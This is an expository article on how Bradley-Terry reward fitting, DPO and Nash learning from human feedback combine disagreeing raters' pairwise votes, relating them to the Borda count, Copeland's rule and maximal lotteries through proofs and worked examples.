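# Bradley-Terry Reward Fitting and Nash Learning as Voting Rules for Raters Who Disagree

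## Training one model on the votes of raters who disagree

Developers usually train a large language model first to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Much of the evidence about what people prefer comes from pairwise votes. A rater reads a prompt (a question, an instruction or a whole conversation so far) and two candidate responses, then says which response is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to use such votes to train a model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a more recent alternative.

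Raters often disagree about the same pair of responses, but the developer usually trains one model for everybody. The training method therefore has to combine conflicting opinions, whether or not anyone designed it to. Elections pose the same problem, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for turning individual preferences into a collective decision, grew out of eighteenth-century work on it. Under idealised conditions, both training methods match known voting rules. Standard RLHF ranks responses as a Borda count would, by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. NLHF chooses a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average.

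### From votes to scores

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a small election with 23 voters and three options, which works just as well for raters and responses. Four raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. Four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. If every rater votes on all three pairs, the tally is this:

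| Pair | Votes | P(first ≻ second) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 11 | 0.52 | +0.04 |
| B against C | 13 to 10 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| C against A | 15 to 8 | 0.65 | +0.30 |

The preference probability P(y ≻ z) is the chance that a randomly drawn rater, asked once, chooses y over z. The margin M(y, z) is P(y ≻ z) minus P(z ≻ y), so it is positive when y wins the pooled vote. Arranged as a matrix, with the row response against the column response, the margins are:

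| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.04 | −0.30 |
| B | −0.04 | 0 | +0.13 |
| C | +0.30 | −0.13 | 0 |

Each of the 23 raters has a consistent ranking, but their pooled votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The usual way to learn from such data is the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y) and supposes that

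P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning about 73% of votes, and a lead of 2 about 88%. To find the scores, the developer minimises the logistic loss

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])),

where the sum runs over all recorded votes, y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. A vote adds little to the loss when the chosen response already leads comfortably, and more the further it trails. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, this loss is the negative log-likelihood of the votes, so its minimum gives the scores under which those votes would have been most probable. In practice a neural network, the reward model, computes r.

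Fitting three free scores to the 23 raters' votes gives about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. Those scores imply that B beats A 56% of the time and C beats B 51% of the time, but the majority preferred A to B and B to C. The majority also preferred C to A, so no scores could match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

The second half of RLHF trains the language model to earn a high score. The model is a policy π, which assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and training maximises

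E_{x∼D} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x, y) − τ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

Here D is the distribution of prompts and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. The weight τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. When τ is small, a slight difference in score can shift much of the probability from one response to another, so Halpern and colleagues warn that this step can magnify aggregation errors that look minor.

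*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF; Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts P(y ≻ z) directly, so it can represent a circle like the one above. Training then searches for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent, max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′), where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random rater prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for votes. NLHF keeps more of the pairwise record than BT fitting does, but it also pools the raters, so P(y ≻ z) reflects the share of raters who prefer y but not who they are or how much they care.

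### Mistakes about one truth, or different values

Two raters who vote differently on the same pair may be making different errors in judging the same thing, or they may want different things. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe both views for voting in general. In the first view, some options are better than others regardless of anyone's preferences, and each vote is a noisy estimate of that quality. The Marquis de Condorcet worked this out in the eighteenth century for voters who each order a pair correctly with some probability above one half. In the second, preferences vary from person to person with no common standard behind them, and voting is meant to find a good compromise.

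BT fitting assumes the first view, in which each response has one true score and each vote adds random error. More votes then bring the estimate closer to the true score, no matter who cast them. On the second view, there is no true score. The same calculation still returns one score per response, but that score is a compromise among the raters, and the loss function determines how it combines their votes.

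We can't tell from the mathematics alone which view is right. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that every scoring rule (any rule that awards points by position in each voter's ranking, such as Borda's) is the maximum likelihood estimator for some pattern of independent errors. So even if a training method looks like statistical estimation, that is no evidence that a single truth lies behind the votes.

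Data on actual raters mostly suggest that their disagreements reflect real differences in preference rather than mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, where four raters judge each of about 10,000 pairs, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs, not counting those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters per pair, the figure was 24%. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs to identify the causes. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and preferring a short answer is hardly a mistake. Ambiguous prompts played a part in about a fifth of disagreements, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. The researchers assigned these causes by their own judgement and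 agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's κ just under 0.6). BT reward models trained on the same data predicted similar score gaps for contested pairs and for pairs where raters agreed.

Raters also disagree because of their values when the responses differ in the values they express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had picked to differ in values, for instance from traditional to secular. Preferences centred on the balanced option in every country, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly one way or another. Because the researchers chose responses that differed in values, the survey doesn't show how often values decide an ordinary vote. They may not do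 so very often, since ordinary candidate responses vary much less. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their average positions fell on the secular and self-expressive side.

Some votes may not reflect a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people asked for an opinion will often form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A better voting rule would not help, because BT fitting and NLHF both start from P(y ≻ z), which gives offhand votes the same weight as firmly held ones.

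### When the choice of rule matters

If the first view were true, and all raters shared one BT utility r with votes that differed only through independent noise, the choice of voting rule would hardly matter. The probability that y beats z would be P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), which rises with r(y) for every z. The response with the highest utility would therefore beat every other response in the pooled vote and have the highest average win rate. Borda's rule would select it, and so would any rule that selects a majority winner.

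Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proved a much more general version for full rankings. In the BT case, one can generate a rater's noisy ranking by drawing first place with probability proportional to e^r, then second place from the remaining responses, and so on. If three responses have weights e^r of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking that lists them in that order has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. Swapping the first two lowers the probability to 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4. In general, swapping the best response with a lesser one ranked above it produces a ranking that is at least as common. The best response therefore wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all raters alike and all responses alike, and never penalises a response for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including Borda, plurality (most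 first places) and Copeland (most pairwise victories).

The guarantee no longer holds when raters have different utilities. The pooled P(y ≻ z) is an average over many raters, each with their own r, and in general it can't be reproduced by giving each response a single score. The reward model also can't distinguish between raters, because their identity is hidden context, meaning that it affects the votes but isn't an input to the model.

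The same votes from the 23 raters produce a different winner under each of three rules. A Borda count with two points for first place and one for second gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places with six, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs, which resolves a circle by dropping its narrowest victory, discards A's win over B and elects B.

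### Axioms and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theorists approach such a case by stating properties that a good rule should have and working out which rules have them, rather than by calculating a true winner. For example, if every rater prefers y to z, the rule should never favour z over y. These properties are usually called axioms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) stresses that they are value judgements, not indubitable truths like the axioms of logic, and that in some settings it is not even desirable to satisfy them all.

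The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, letting no one person dictate the result, and ordering any two options solely by how people compare those two. Borda's rule violates the last condition. It places C above B, although B wins that pair 13 to 10, because C does well against A. If A is removed, B ranks above C. NLHF gives up the collective ranking and returns only a probability for each response.

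Conitzer and colleagues argue for treating training as voting. They say standard RLHF already merges conflicting opinions, but opaquely, so developers should choose the merging rule deliberately and draw on social choice theory, which studies the pitfalls of such rules. One proposal is to have a jury rank the responses to each prompt and to merge the rankings with an explicit voting rule before fitting any reward. Another is to predict each rater's scores separately and combine the predictions over a representative sample of the people affected. They expect fairer systems, better accuracy on factual questions and wider public acceptance. These benefits are still conjectures, but the argument for choosing a rule deliberately does not depend on them, because standard RLHF merges opinions anyway.

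### How training differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the main limits of the analogy with elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas the possible responses to a prompt are practically endless and raters see only a sample of them. Saying that a response beats all others means little without a fixed list of responses, which a language model usually generates.

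Voters in an election also tend to judge all the candidates, whereas each rater judges only a few pairs, and most pairs get few votes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that no two raters judge the same item in PRISM, a widely used preference dataset. Few datasets keep several raters' separate votes on each item. P(y ≻ z) cannot be estimated reliably from a single vote. Even with four votes, the standard error is 0.25 when opinion is evenly split, which is far too large to detect a lead like A's over B.

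Finally, an election ends once it has a winner, but a reward model is then used to score responses to prompts, neither of which any rater has seen, on behalf of people who never voted. It is hard for outsiders to check how well the raters represent those people. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), since 2022 the developers of major models have virtually stopped reporting who their raters are.

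Dai and Fleisig conclude that preference learning involves two problems, aggregating votes and generalising from them, and that RLHF research had dealt almost exclusively with the second. They restate voting axioms such as unanimity in terms of scores. Unanimity then requires that if everyone in the population values y above z by more than some amount ε, the learned scores must differ by more than ε in the same direction, even for responses and people absent from the data. The proofs that link BT fitting to the Borda count and NLHF to maximal lotteries set generalisation aside. They assume one prompt, a finite list of responses and exactly known preference probabilities, and the BT proof also assumes that each response's score can vary freely.

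## Why Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda score

### Hidden context

Hidden context includes more than a rater's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes four sources of it. The first is unseen circumstances, such as the day of the week or the month, which may affect a rater's choice but are missing from the training data. The second is mixed objectives. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for instance, combines votes on which response is more helpful with votes on which is less harmful, and once a developer pools them, the reward model's input doesn't show which question a rater was answering. The third is diversity among raters. If users of a college-admissions chatbot vote on whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, their incomes will affect their votes, but the reward model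 gets no information about income. The fourth is erratic choice, since people misjudge things and may choose differently on another day.

All four fit one formula. Let u(y, h) be the utility of response y in hidden context h. A rater in context h picks the response with the higher utility and tosses a coin if the two are equal, so

P(y ≻ z) = Pr[u(y, h) > u(z, h)] + ½ · Pr[u(y, h) = u(z, h)],

where the probabilities are over random draws of h. If P(y ≻ z) is 0.7, perhaps 70% of raters always prefer y, or perhaps every rater prefers y 70% of the time. BT fitting gives the same scores either way, because it depends on the votes only through P.

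### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the developer's pipeline draws candidate responses to a prompt at random, drawing response z with probability q(z). The Borda score of y is its average chance of beating a response drawn this way:

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z) · P(y ≻ z).

If the draw is y itself, it counts as a tie, so P(y ≻ y) = ½. When the pipeline draws every response equally often, this gives the same order as counting Borda points, because a response gets one point from a rater for each pairwise vote it would win from that rater.

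Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues states that if the scores r minimise the BT loss, then r(y) > r(z) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(z). The proof below follows the shorter version in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, which also allows for uneven sampling.

With unlimited data, the logistic loss becomes an average over all possible votes, each weighted by how often it occurs:

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z q(y) q(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

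Now raise one score, r(y), slightly and see how the loss changes. The derivative of −log σ(t) is σ(t) − 1. For a given opponent z, the votes that y wins therefore contribute −P(y ≻ z)(1 − σ(r(y) − r(z))) to the slope, and the votes that y loses contribute P(z ≻ y) σ(r(y) − r(z)). Since P(z ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ z), most of this cancels, which leaves

∂L/∂r(y) = q(y) Σ_z q(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

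The bracket is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y against z, minus the actual win rate. At the minimum this slope is zero for every response. Dividing by q(y) and moving the actual win rates to the left gives

Σ_z q(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, and the right side is its average fitted win rate, so the two are equal for every response at the minimum.

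It remains to show that a higher average fitted win rate means a higher reward. Let f(t) = Σ_z q(z) σ(t − r(z)) be the average win rate that the model would predict for a response with reward t. The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. By the equation above, Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every y, so if one response has a higher Borda score than another, it also has a higher reward.

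The original version of the theorem adds a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², to the loss so that a minimum always exists. The Borda score then equals the average fitted win rate plus a multiple of r(y). This sum still rises strictly with r(y), so r(y) and the Borda score rank responses in the same order.

The proof does not require the votes to follow a BT model, although Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists a correct BT model among the conditions for the Borda link. The scores reproduce each response's average pairwise probability even if the model is wrong, but they reproduce every individual pairwise probability only if it is correct.

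### A worked example

Take 100 raters, of whom 51 rank three responses A ≻ B ≻ C and 49 rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. A beats B by 51 to 49 and beats C by the same margin, while all 100 raters prefer B to C. Against the other two responses, the average win rates are:

- A: (0.51 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.51
- B: (0.49 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.745
- C: (0.49 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.245

No set of scores can match all three pairwise results. To match A's two narrow wins, B and C would both have to sit just below A and level with each other, yet every rater prefers B to C. Minimising the loss with r(A) set to 0 gives about 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C, which is the Borda order. The fitted model gets every pair wrong by about the same amount:

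| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted prediction | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% | −18 |
| A over C | 51% | 69% | +18 |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | −18 |

The fitted model predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, but only 49% of raters prefer B. For each response, however, the two errors cancel. B's actual win rates are 49% and 100%, its fitted win rates are 67% and 82%, and both sets average 74.5%. The errors also cancel for the 23 raters in the previous section, where they are smaller, at about 8 points for every pair.

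The reward model ranks B first, although A is the first choice of 51 raters and wins both of its pairwise votes. A loses because the other 49 raters put it last, while nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda rewards breadth of acceptability. It tends to favour compromises over responses that some people love and others hate, and its critics say this makes it favour bland responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could be one reason trained models can feel like a "safe average", even without explicit safety tuning. The theorem makes that plausible, but we can't tell from it how much of the blandness of real models comes from the loss and how much from other parts of training.

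### What the proof needs

The scores must first have a finite best fit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give a sufficient condition that every response wins at least one vote against every other. The worked example fails this condition because C never beats B, but it still has a finite fit. The exact requirement is only that the responses cannot be divided into two groups where one group never loses a vote to the other. C beats A in 49 votes and A beats B in 51, so no such division exists here. If all 100 raters had preferred A to both alternatives, r(A) would have risen without limit.

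The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, the first-order condition still holds for the sample's votes, so each response wins as many votes as the fitted model predicts. If the sample covers every pair equally often, the reward model therefore ranks responses by votes won in the sample, and that order may differ from the population's. Among the 23 raters, C's Borda score leads B's by only 0.02. If a developer sampled 800 votes on each pair from a large population with the same preferences, the standard error of the estimated lead would be about as large as the lead itself.

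The Borda ranking also requires that each response's score can be adjusted independently. In a neural network the scores share parameters, so training can't adjust one response's score without changing others. At the network's minimum, certain weighted sums of the errors are zero, but the errors for any one response need not sum to zero. With a restricted reward model, the learned order can even contradict a preference that every rater shares.

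Finally, the pipeline must draw the two responses in a pair independently. Suppose instead that it shows the pair {y, z} with probability proportional to some weight w(y, z). Setting the slope to zero now gives

Σ_z w(y, z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z w(y, z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Without independent sampling, each response's actual and fitted win rates still agree on average over its own opponents. But each response now has its own version of the function f that converts scores into win rates, whereas under independent sampling all responses shared one. A higher win rate may therefore just reflect weaker opponents.

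With the 23 raters, changing how often each pair is shown can reverse the ranking. Suppose the pipeline shows A against B half the time and B against C the other half, but never A against C. The BT model can then exactly match both observed results (12 to 11 for A over B, and 13 to 10 for B over C). With B's score set to 0, A scores log(12/11) = 0.09 and C scores log(10/13) = −0.26. This ranks them A, B, C, the reverse of the Borda order when all pairs are equally common. A and B each win 12/23 of their votes, but their scores differ because A is compared only with B, while B is also compared with C. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 59% of the time, but 65% of raters prefer C.

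The theorem still fails if opponents are weighted by how often they appear in those pairs, where B fills half of the places and A and C fill a quarter each. With these weights, the Borda scores are 0.511 for B, 0.505 for C and 0.473 for A, so the fitted order still doesn't match the Borda order.

Real pipelines could easily produce correlated pairs, for example by matching responses that look similar in quality or by pairing a draft with its revision. The risk may be substantial, since Gölz and colleagues also found that with correlated pairs, there is no general bound on how much average utility RLHF can lose.

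### The choice of opponents matters

Even when the pipeline draws responses independently, the Borda score depends on which ones it draws. In the 51/49 example, let q(C) be the share of draws that produce C. The difference between the scores of B and A is then

Borda(B) − Borda(A) = 0.5 · q(C) − 0.01.

B therefore ranks first if C makes up more than 2% of the draws, and A ranks first if C makes up less. C's share decides whether A or B ranks higher, even though C is nobody's first choice, because every rater prefers B to C, while A beats C only 51% of the time.

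Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a similar example with noisy raters. Half of the raters assign utilities of 6, 1 and 4 to responses U, V and W, and the other half assign 3, 9 and 4. Each rater votes according to a BT model with their own utilities. V barely beats U in the pooled vote, but U does slightly better than V against W. If U and V are equally common, raising the share of W from 2% to 4% moves U above V in the fitted ranking. The raters' utilities are the same in both cases, and collecting more data would not reverse the switch.

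They also estimated how often this might happen with real opinions, using 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, then computed Borda scores under different sampling distributions. For 306 questions (20%), some change from uniform sampling altered the order of the options, and for 136 it altered the winner. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the order. Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next car, and a 20% shift changed which answer came first.

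These figures are only a rough guide to language models. The pairwise preferences came from a model fitted to survey answers rather than from pairwise votes, and the sampling distributions were hypothetical. But real preference datasets are not neutral samples of possible responses. Developers often generate candidates with the model they are about to train, so a response's reward depends partly on what that model already tends to write. Stanford notes that some pipelines also oversample longer or more controversial outputs.

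### Where the result comes from

Ernst Zermelo derived the central equation in 1929 while studying how to rank players in a tournament. He chose strengths that made the observed results most probable and found that each player's expected number of wins then equalled the actual number. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and others restated it in 1969 and 1983. All of these authors assumed that a BT model had generated the results.

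Lowell Anderson and colleagues made the connection to voting in 2009, when they compared Borda voting with Zermelo's ranking and stated the theorem in nearly its present form. In 2014 Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal published related results on ranking from pairwise data. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who credit that work, added the account of hidden context and applied the theorem to RLHF. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) later restated the theorem without the penalty on large scores.

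The same reasoning applies whenever someone fits one BT model to votes from a mixed population. Gölz and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users choose between the answers of two language models. It ranks the models by BT score, which in their analysis effectively ranks them by Borda score.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023, which trains a policy on pairwise votes without a separate reward model. The Borda result also applies to DPO because DPO minimises the same loss, written in terms of the policy.

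For a given reward r, the policy that maximises expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

The BT loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the unknown log Z cancels. DPO puts the remaining expression into the loss and trains π directly:

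L(π) = −Σ log σ(τ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − τ log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))).

In DPO, τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) replaces r(y), and the same proof applies. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO's ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) ranks responses in the same order as the Borda score. The other conditions still apply, but the requirement that each response have a free score becomes a requirement that the policy be able to change each response's probability freely.

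They also trained a small simulated policy with DPO on votes from three types of rater, with 40 possible responses to each prompt. The resulting order largely matched the Borda order, and they attribute the small departures from the theory to limited data and imperfect optimisation. Identity preference optimisation, a related method, uses the Borda score as its objective.

Stanford also says that DPO raises the probability of responses in proportion to their Borda scores, but only the order follows from the theorem. In the 51/49 example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability. Probabilities proportional to the Borda scores would be 34%, 50% and 16%. DPO gives 29%, 58% and 13% with τ = 1, and it gives B about 99.9% with τ = 0.1.

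The theorem also concerns changes in probability, not final probabilities. If the reference policy had started with 60% on A and 20% on each of the others, DPO with τ = 1 would produce about 55% on A, 37% on B and 8% on the third response. B gains the most, but A is still the most likely response.

### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several votes on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice as the training label. Halpern and colleagues report that developers of many prominent systems have done this, treating the size of the majority as noise. This practice changes the voting rule even though the loss function stays the same.

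If each label reflects the majority of the whole population, then P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 when y wins the pairwise vote, 0 when it loses and ½ when there is a tie. Averaging these values over opponents gives the share of pairwise contests that y wins. Ranking responses by this number is the Copeland rule. (If the pipeline samples some opponents more often than others, contests against them count for more.)

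In the 51/49 example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the order changes from B, A, C to A, B, C. The labels no longer record that A's wins were narrow or that B's win over C was unanimous. Because A never loses, its score would rise without limit unless the fit included a penalty on large scores. Among the 23 raters, each response wins one contest and loses one, so the best fit gives all three the same score, and the small differences between their Borda scores disappear.

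A majority of three or five raters isn't a reliable guide to the majority of a population, though. If 51% of a large population prefers A to B, the majority among three randomly chosen raters will favour A only 51.5% of the time, so the labels are hardly more one-sided than individual votes. For A to overtake B in the fitted scores, the labels would have to favour A more than two thirds of the time, which would take roughly 460 raters per pair. With panels of three to five, which are typical of datasets that collect several votes per pair, BT fitting still behaves much like Borda on close questions. It moves towards Copeland faster on lopsided questions, because a panel of three agrees with an 80% majority about 90% of the time.

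Copeland is possible here because it depends only on pairwise results, whereas plurality depends on how many raters rank each response first. If one rater ranks B ≻ A ≻ C and another ranks C ≻ A ≻ B, all three pairwise votes are tied. They are also tied if the rankings are A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ A, but A has no first places in the first case and one in the second. No training method that uses only P(y ≻ z) can therefore implement plurality. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, of all the rules that award points by position in each rater's ranking, Borda is the only one that pairwise proportions can determine.

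## Why the Nash policy is a maximal lottery

NLHF also works from pairwise proportions, but it looks for a policy that no other policy beats, rather than awarding points as Borda does. If one response beats all the others in the pooled vote, the policy can give that response every time. When the votes form a cycle, every response loses to some other response, so the policy has to mix several of them. The best mixture is a maximal lottery, which social choice theorists had studied for decades before NLHF.

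### The margin game

Imagine two players who each submit a probability distribution over the responses to one prompt. The first submits p and the second submits q. A referee draws y from p and z from q, and the second player pays the first the margin M(y, z). If the margin is negative, the first player pays instead. On average the first player receives

V(p, q) = Σ_y Σ_z p(y) q(z) M(y, z).

The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also symmetric because both players choose from the same responses and M(z, y) = −M(y, z). Swapping p and q therefore reverses the sign of V, so two players who submit the same distribution break even on average.

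A maximal lottery is a distribution p for which V(p, q) ≥ 0 for every opponent distribution q. We only need to check opponents who always give the same response, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against the responses in it.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a distribution exists. For any zero-sum game with finitely many options,

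max over p of min over q of V(p, q) = min over q of max over p of V(p, q).

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee. It can't exceed zero, because the second player could copy p and break even. The right side is the lowest limit the second player can put on the first player's winnings. It can't fall below zero, because the first player could copy q. The two sides are equal, so both are zero, and some p guarantees the first player at least zero.

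To find that p, a developer can solve a linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear:

maximise v, subject to Σ_y p(y) M(y, z) ≥ v for every response z, Σ_y p(y) = 1, and p(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

There is one constraint for each response the opponent could give, and the best v is always zero. According to Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of responses. They use the same calculation to compare AI agents, treating each task as a voter. To get a full ranking, they remove the agents that the solution gives positive probability and solve the game again for the rest.

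There is usually just one maximal lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that there is always exactly one when an odd number of voters have strict rankings. But if two responses split the vote 50–50, every mixture of them is maximal.

### A cycle worked through

Suppose that 100 raters rank three responses. Thirty rank them A, B, C from best to worst, 40 rank them B, C, A, 15 rank them C, A, B and 15 rank them A, C, B. A then beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The margins, with the row response against the column response, are:

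| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

The maximal lottery gives A with probability 4/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 2/7. Its expected margin against each response is zero:

- Against A: 1/7 × (−0.2) + 2/7 × 0.1 = 0
- Against B: 4/7 × 0.2 + 2/7 × (−0.4) = 0
- Against C: 4/7 × (−0.1) + 1/7 × 0.4 = 0

The probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. To see why, suppose the opponent always gives B. The lottery gains 0.2 whenever it produces A and loses 0.4 whenever it produces C, so it must produce A twice as often as C to break even. If the opponent always gives C, the lottery loses 0.1 on each A and gains 0.4 on each B, so it must produce A four times as often as B to break even. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore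 in the ratio 4 to 1 to 2.

A response gets a large share when the lottery would otherwise lose to another response on average. C loses badly to B, so a lottery that includes C needs a large share of A, which beats B. B is included only to offset losses to C, and its share can be small because C beats only A, and only narrowly.

BT fitting orders the responses very differently:

| Response | Borda score | BT score, with B at 0 | Maximal lottery |
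|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | −0.07 | 57% |
| B | 0.55 | 0 | 14% |
| C | 0.425 | −0.34 | 29% |

BT fitting ranks B first, but B has the lowest probability in the lottery. With a small enough τ, RLHF would produce B almost every time, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B.

B owes its high Borda score to its large win over C, but in the margin game that win mostly helps A. If B instead beat C by 80 to 20, with the other two votes unchanged, B's Borda score would rise from 0.55 to 0.6, but its probability in the lottery would fall from 1/7 to 1/9. It is odd for a voting rule to make an option less likely when more raters prefer it.

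The 23 raters from the first section give a similar reversal. C has the highest Borda score, but the lottery gives C a probability of only 1/11, against 3/11 for A and 7/11 for B. The two methods can also favor the same option in a cycle. If A beat B by a margin of 0.05, B beat C by 0.25 and C beat A by 0.30, then B would have both the highest Borda score and the largest probability, one half.

Munos and colleagues use a more symmetrical cycle to argue that the lottery reflects diverse preferences better than RLHF does. Their population has three types of rater in nearly equal numbers. The first type always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of about one third, and these probabilities change only slightly when the group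 sizes change slightly. The RLHF winner switches from one response to another when the first type goes from slightly less common than the others to slightly more common.

The example shows that the lottery can be more stable, but it isn't always. With only two responses, the lottery jumps from one to the other as soon as the majority changes. Its probabilities also don't represent the shares of raters who favor each response. In the example from Munos and colleagues, the third response's probability equals the share of raters of the first type, who have no preference between that response and any other.

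### From the margin game to NLHF

NLHF's objective uses preference probabilities instead of margins, but the difference is only one of scale. Since P(y ≻ z) = ½ + ½ M(y, z), averaging over two policies for a single prompt gives

P(π ≻ π′) = ½ + ½ V(π, π′).

Halving the payoffs and adding a constant does not change which policy does best against its strongest opponent. So with no KL penalty and a finite list of responses, the NLHF policy is a maximal lottery.

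Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the margins themselves and call the solution the minimax winner. They also liken reward fitting to Copeland's rule, but this doesn't contradict the Borda result, because their formula adds up a response's margins against all the others, which produces the Borda order. The formula matches Copeland's rule in their example because every vote there is either unanimous or tied.

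The full NLHF objective averages over prompts. A policy that can choose its answers to each prompt freely can play a separate maximal lottery for each one. A neural network can't always do this because its parameters are shared across prompts. If the set of policies it can represent includes mixtures of its members, the best policy in that set still breaks even or better against any other in the set, averaged over prompts, though it may lose on particular prompts.

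Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equivalence holds if each rater who is indifferent between two responses counts as half a vote for each. A response must also tie with itself, so the payoff for drawing the same response twice must be ½. Suppose that this payoff is 0 instead, and that 60 of 100 raters prefer y to z while the other 40 prefer z. The best policy in this altered game gives y only 40% of the time, even though y wins the vote.

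Raters often have to pick one response even when they like both equally. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this does no harm if indifferent raters choose at random, because each response then gets half of their votes on average. Some indifferent raters may instead pick whichever response they see first, so the developer should randomise the order. If 35 raters prefer y, 45 prefer z and 20 like both equally, always showing y first could turn a 45–35 win for z into a 55–45 win for y.

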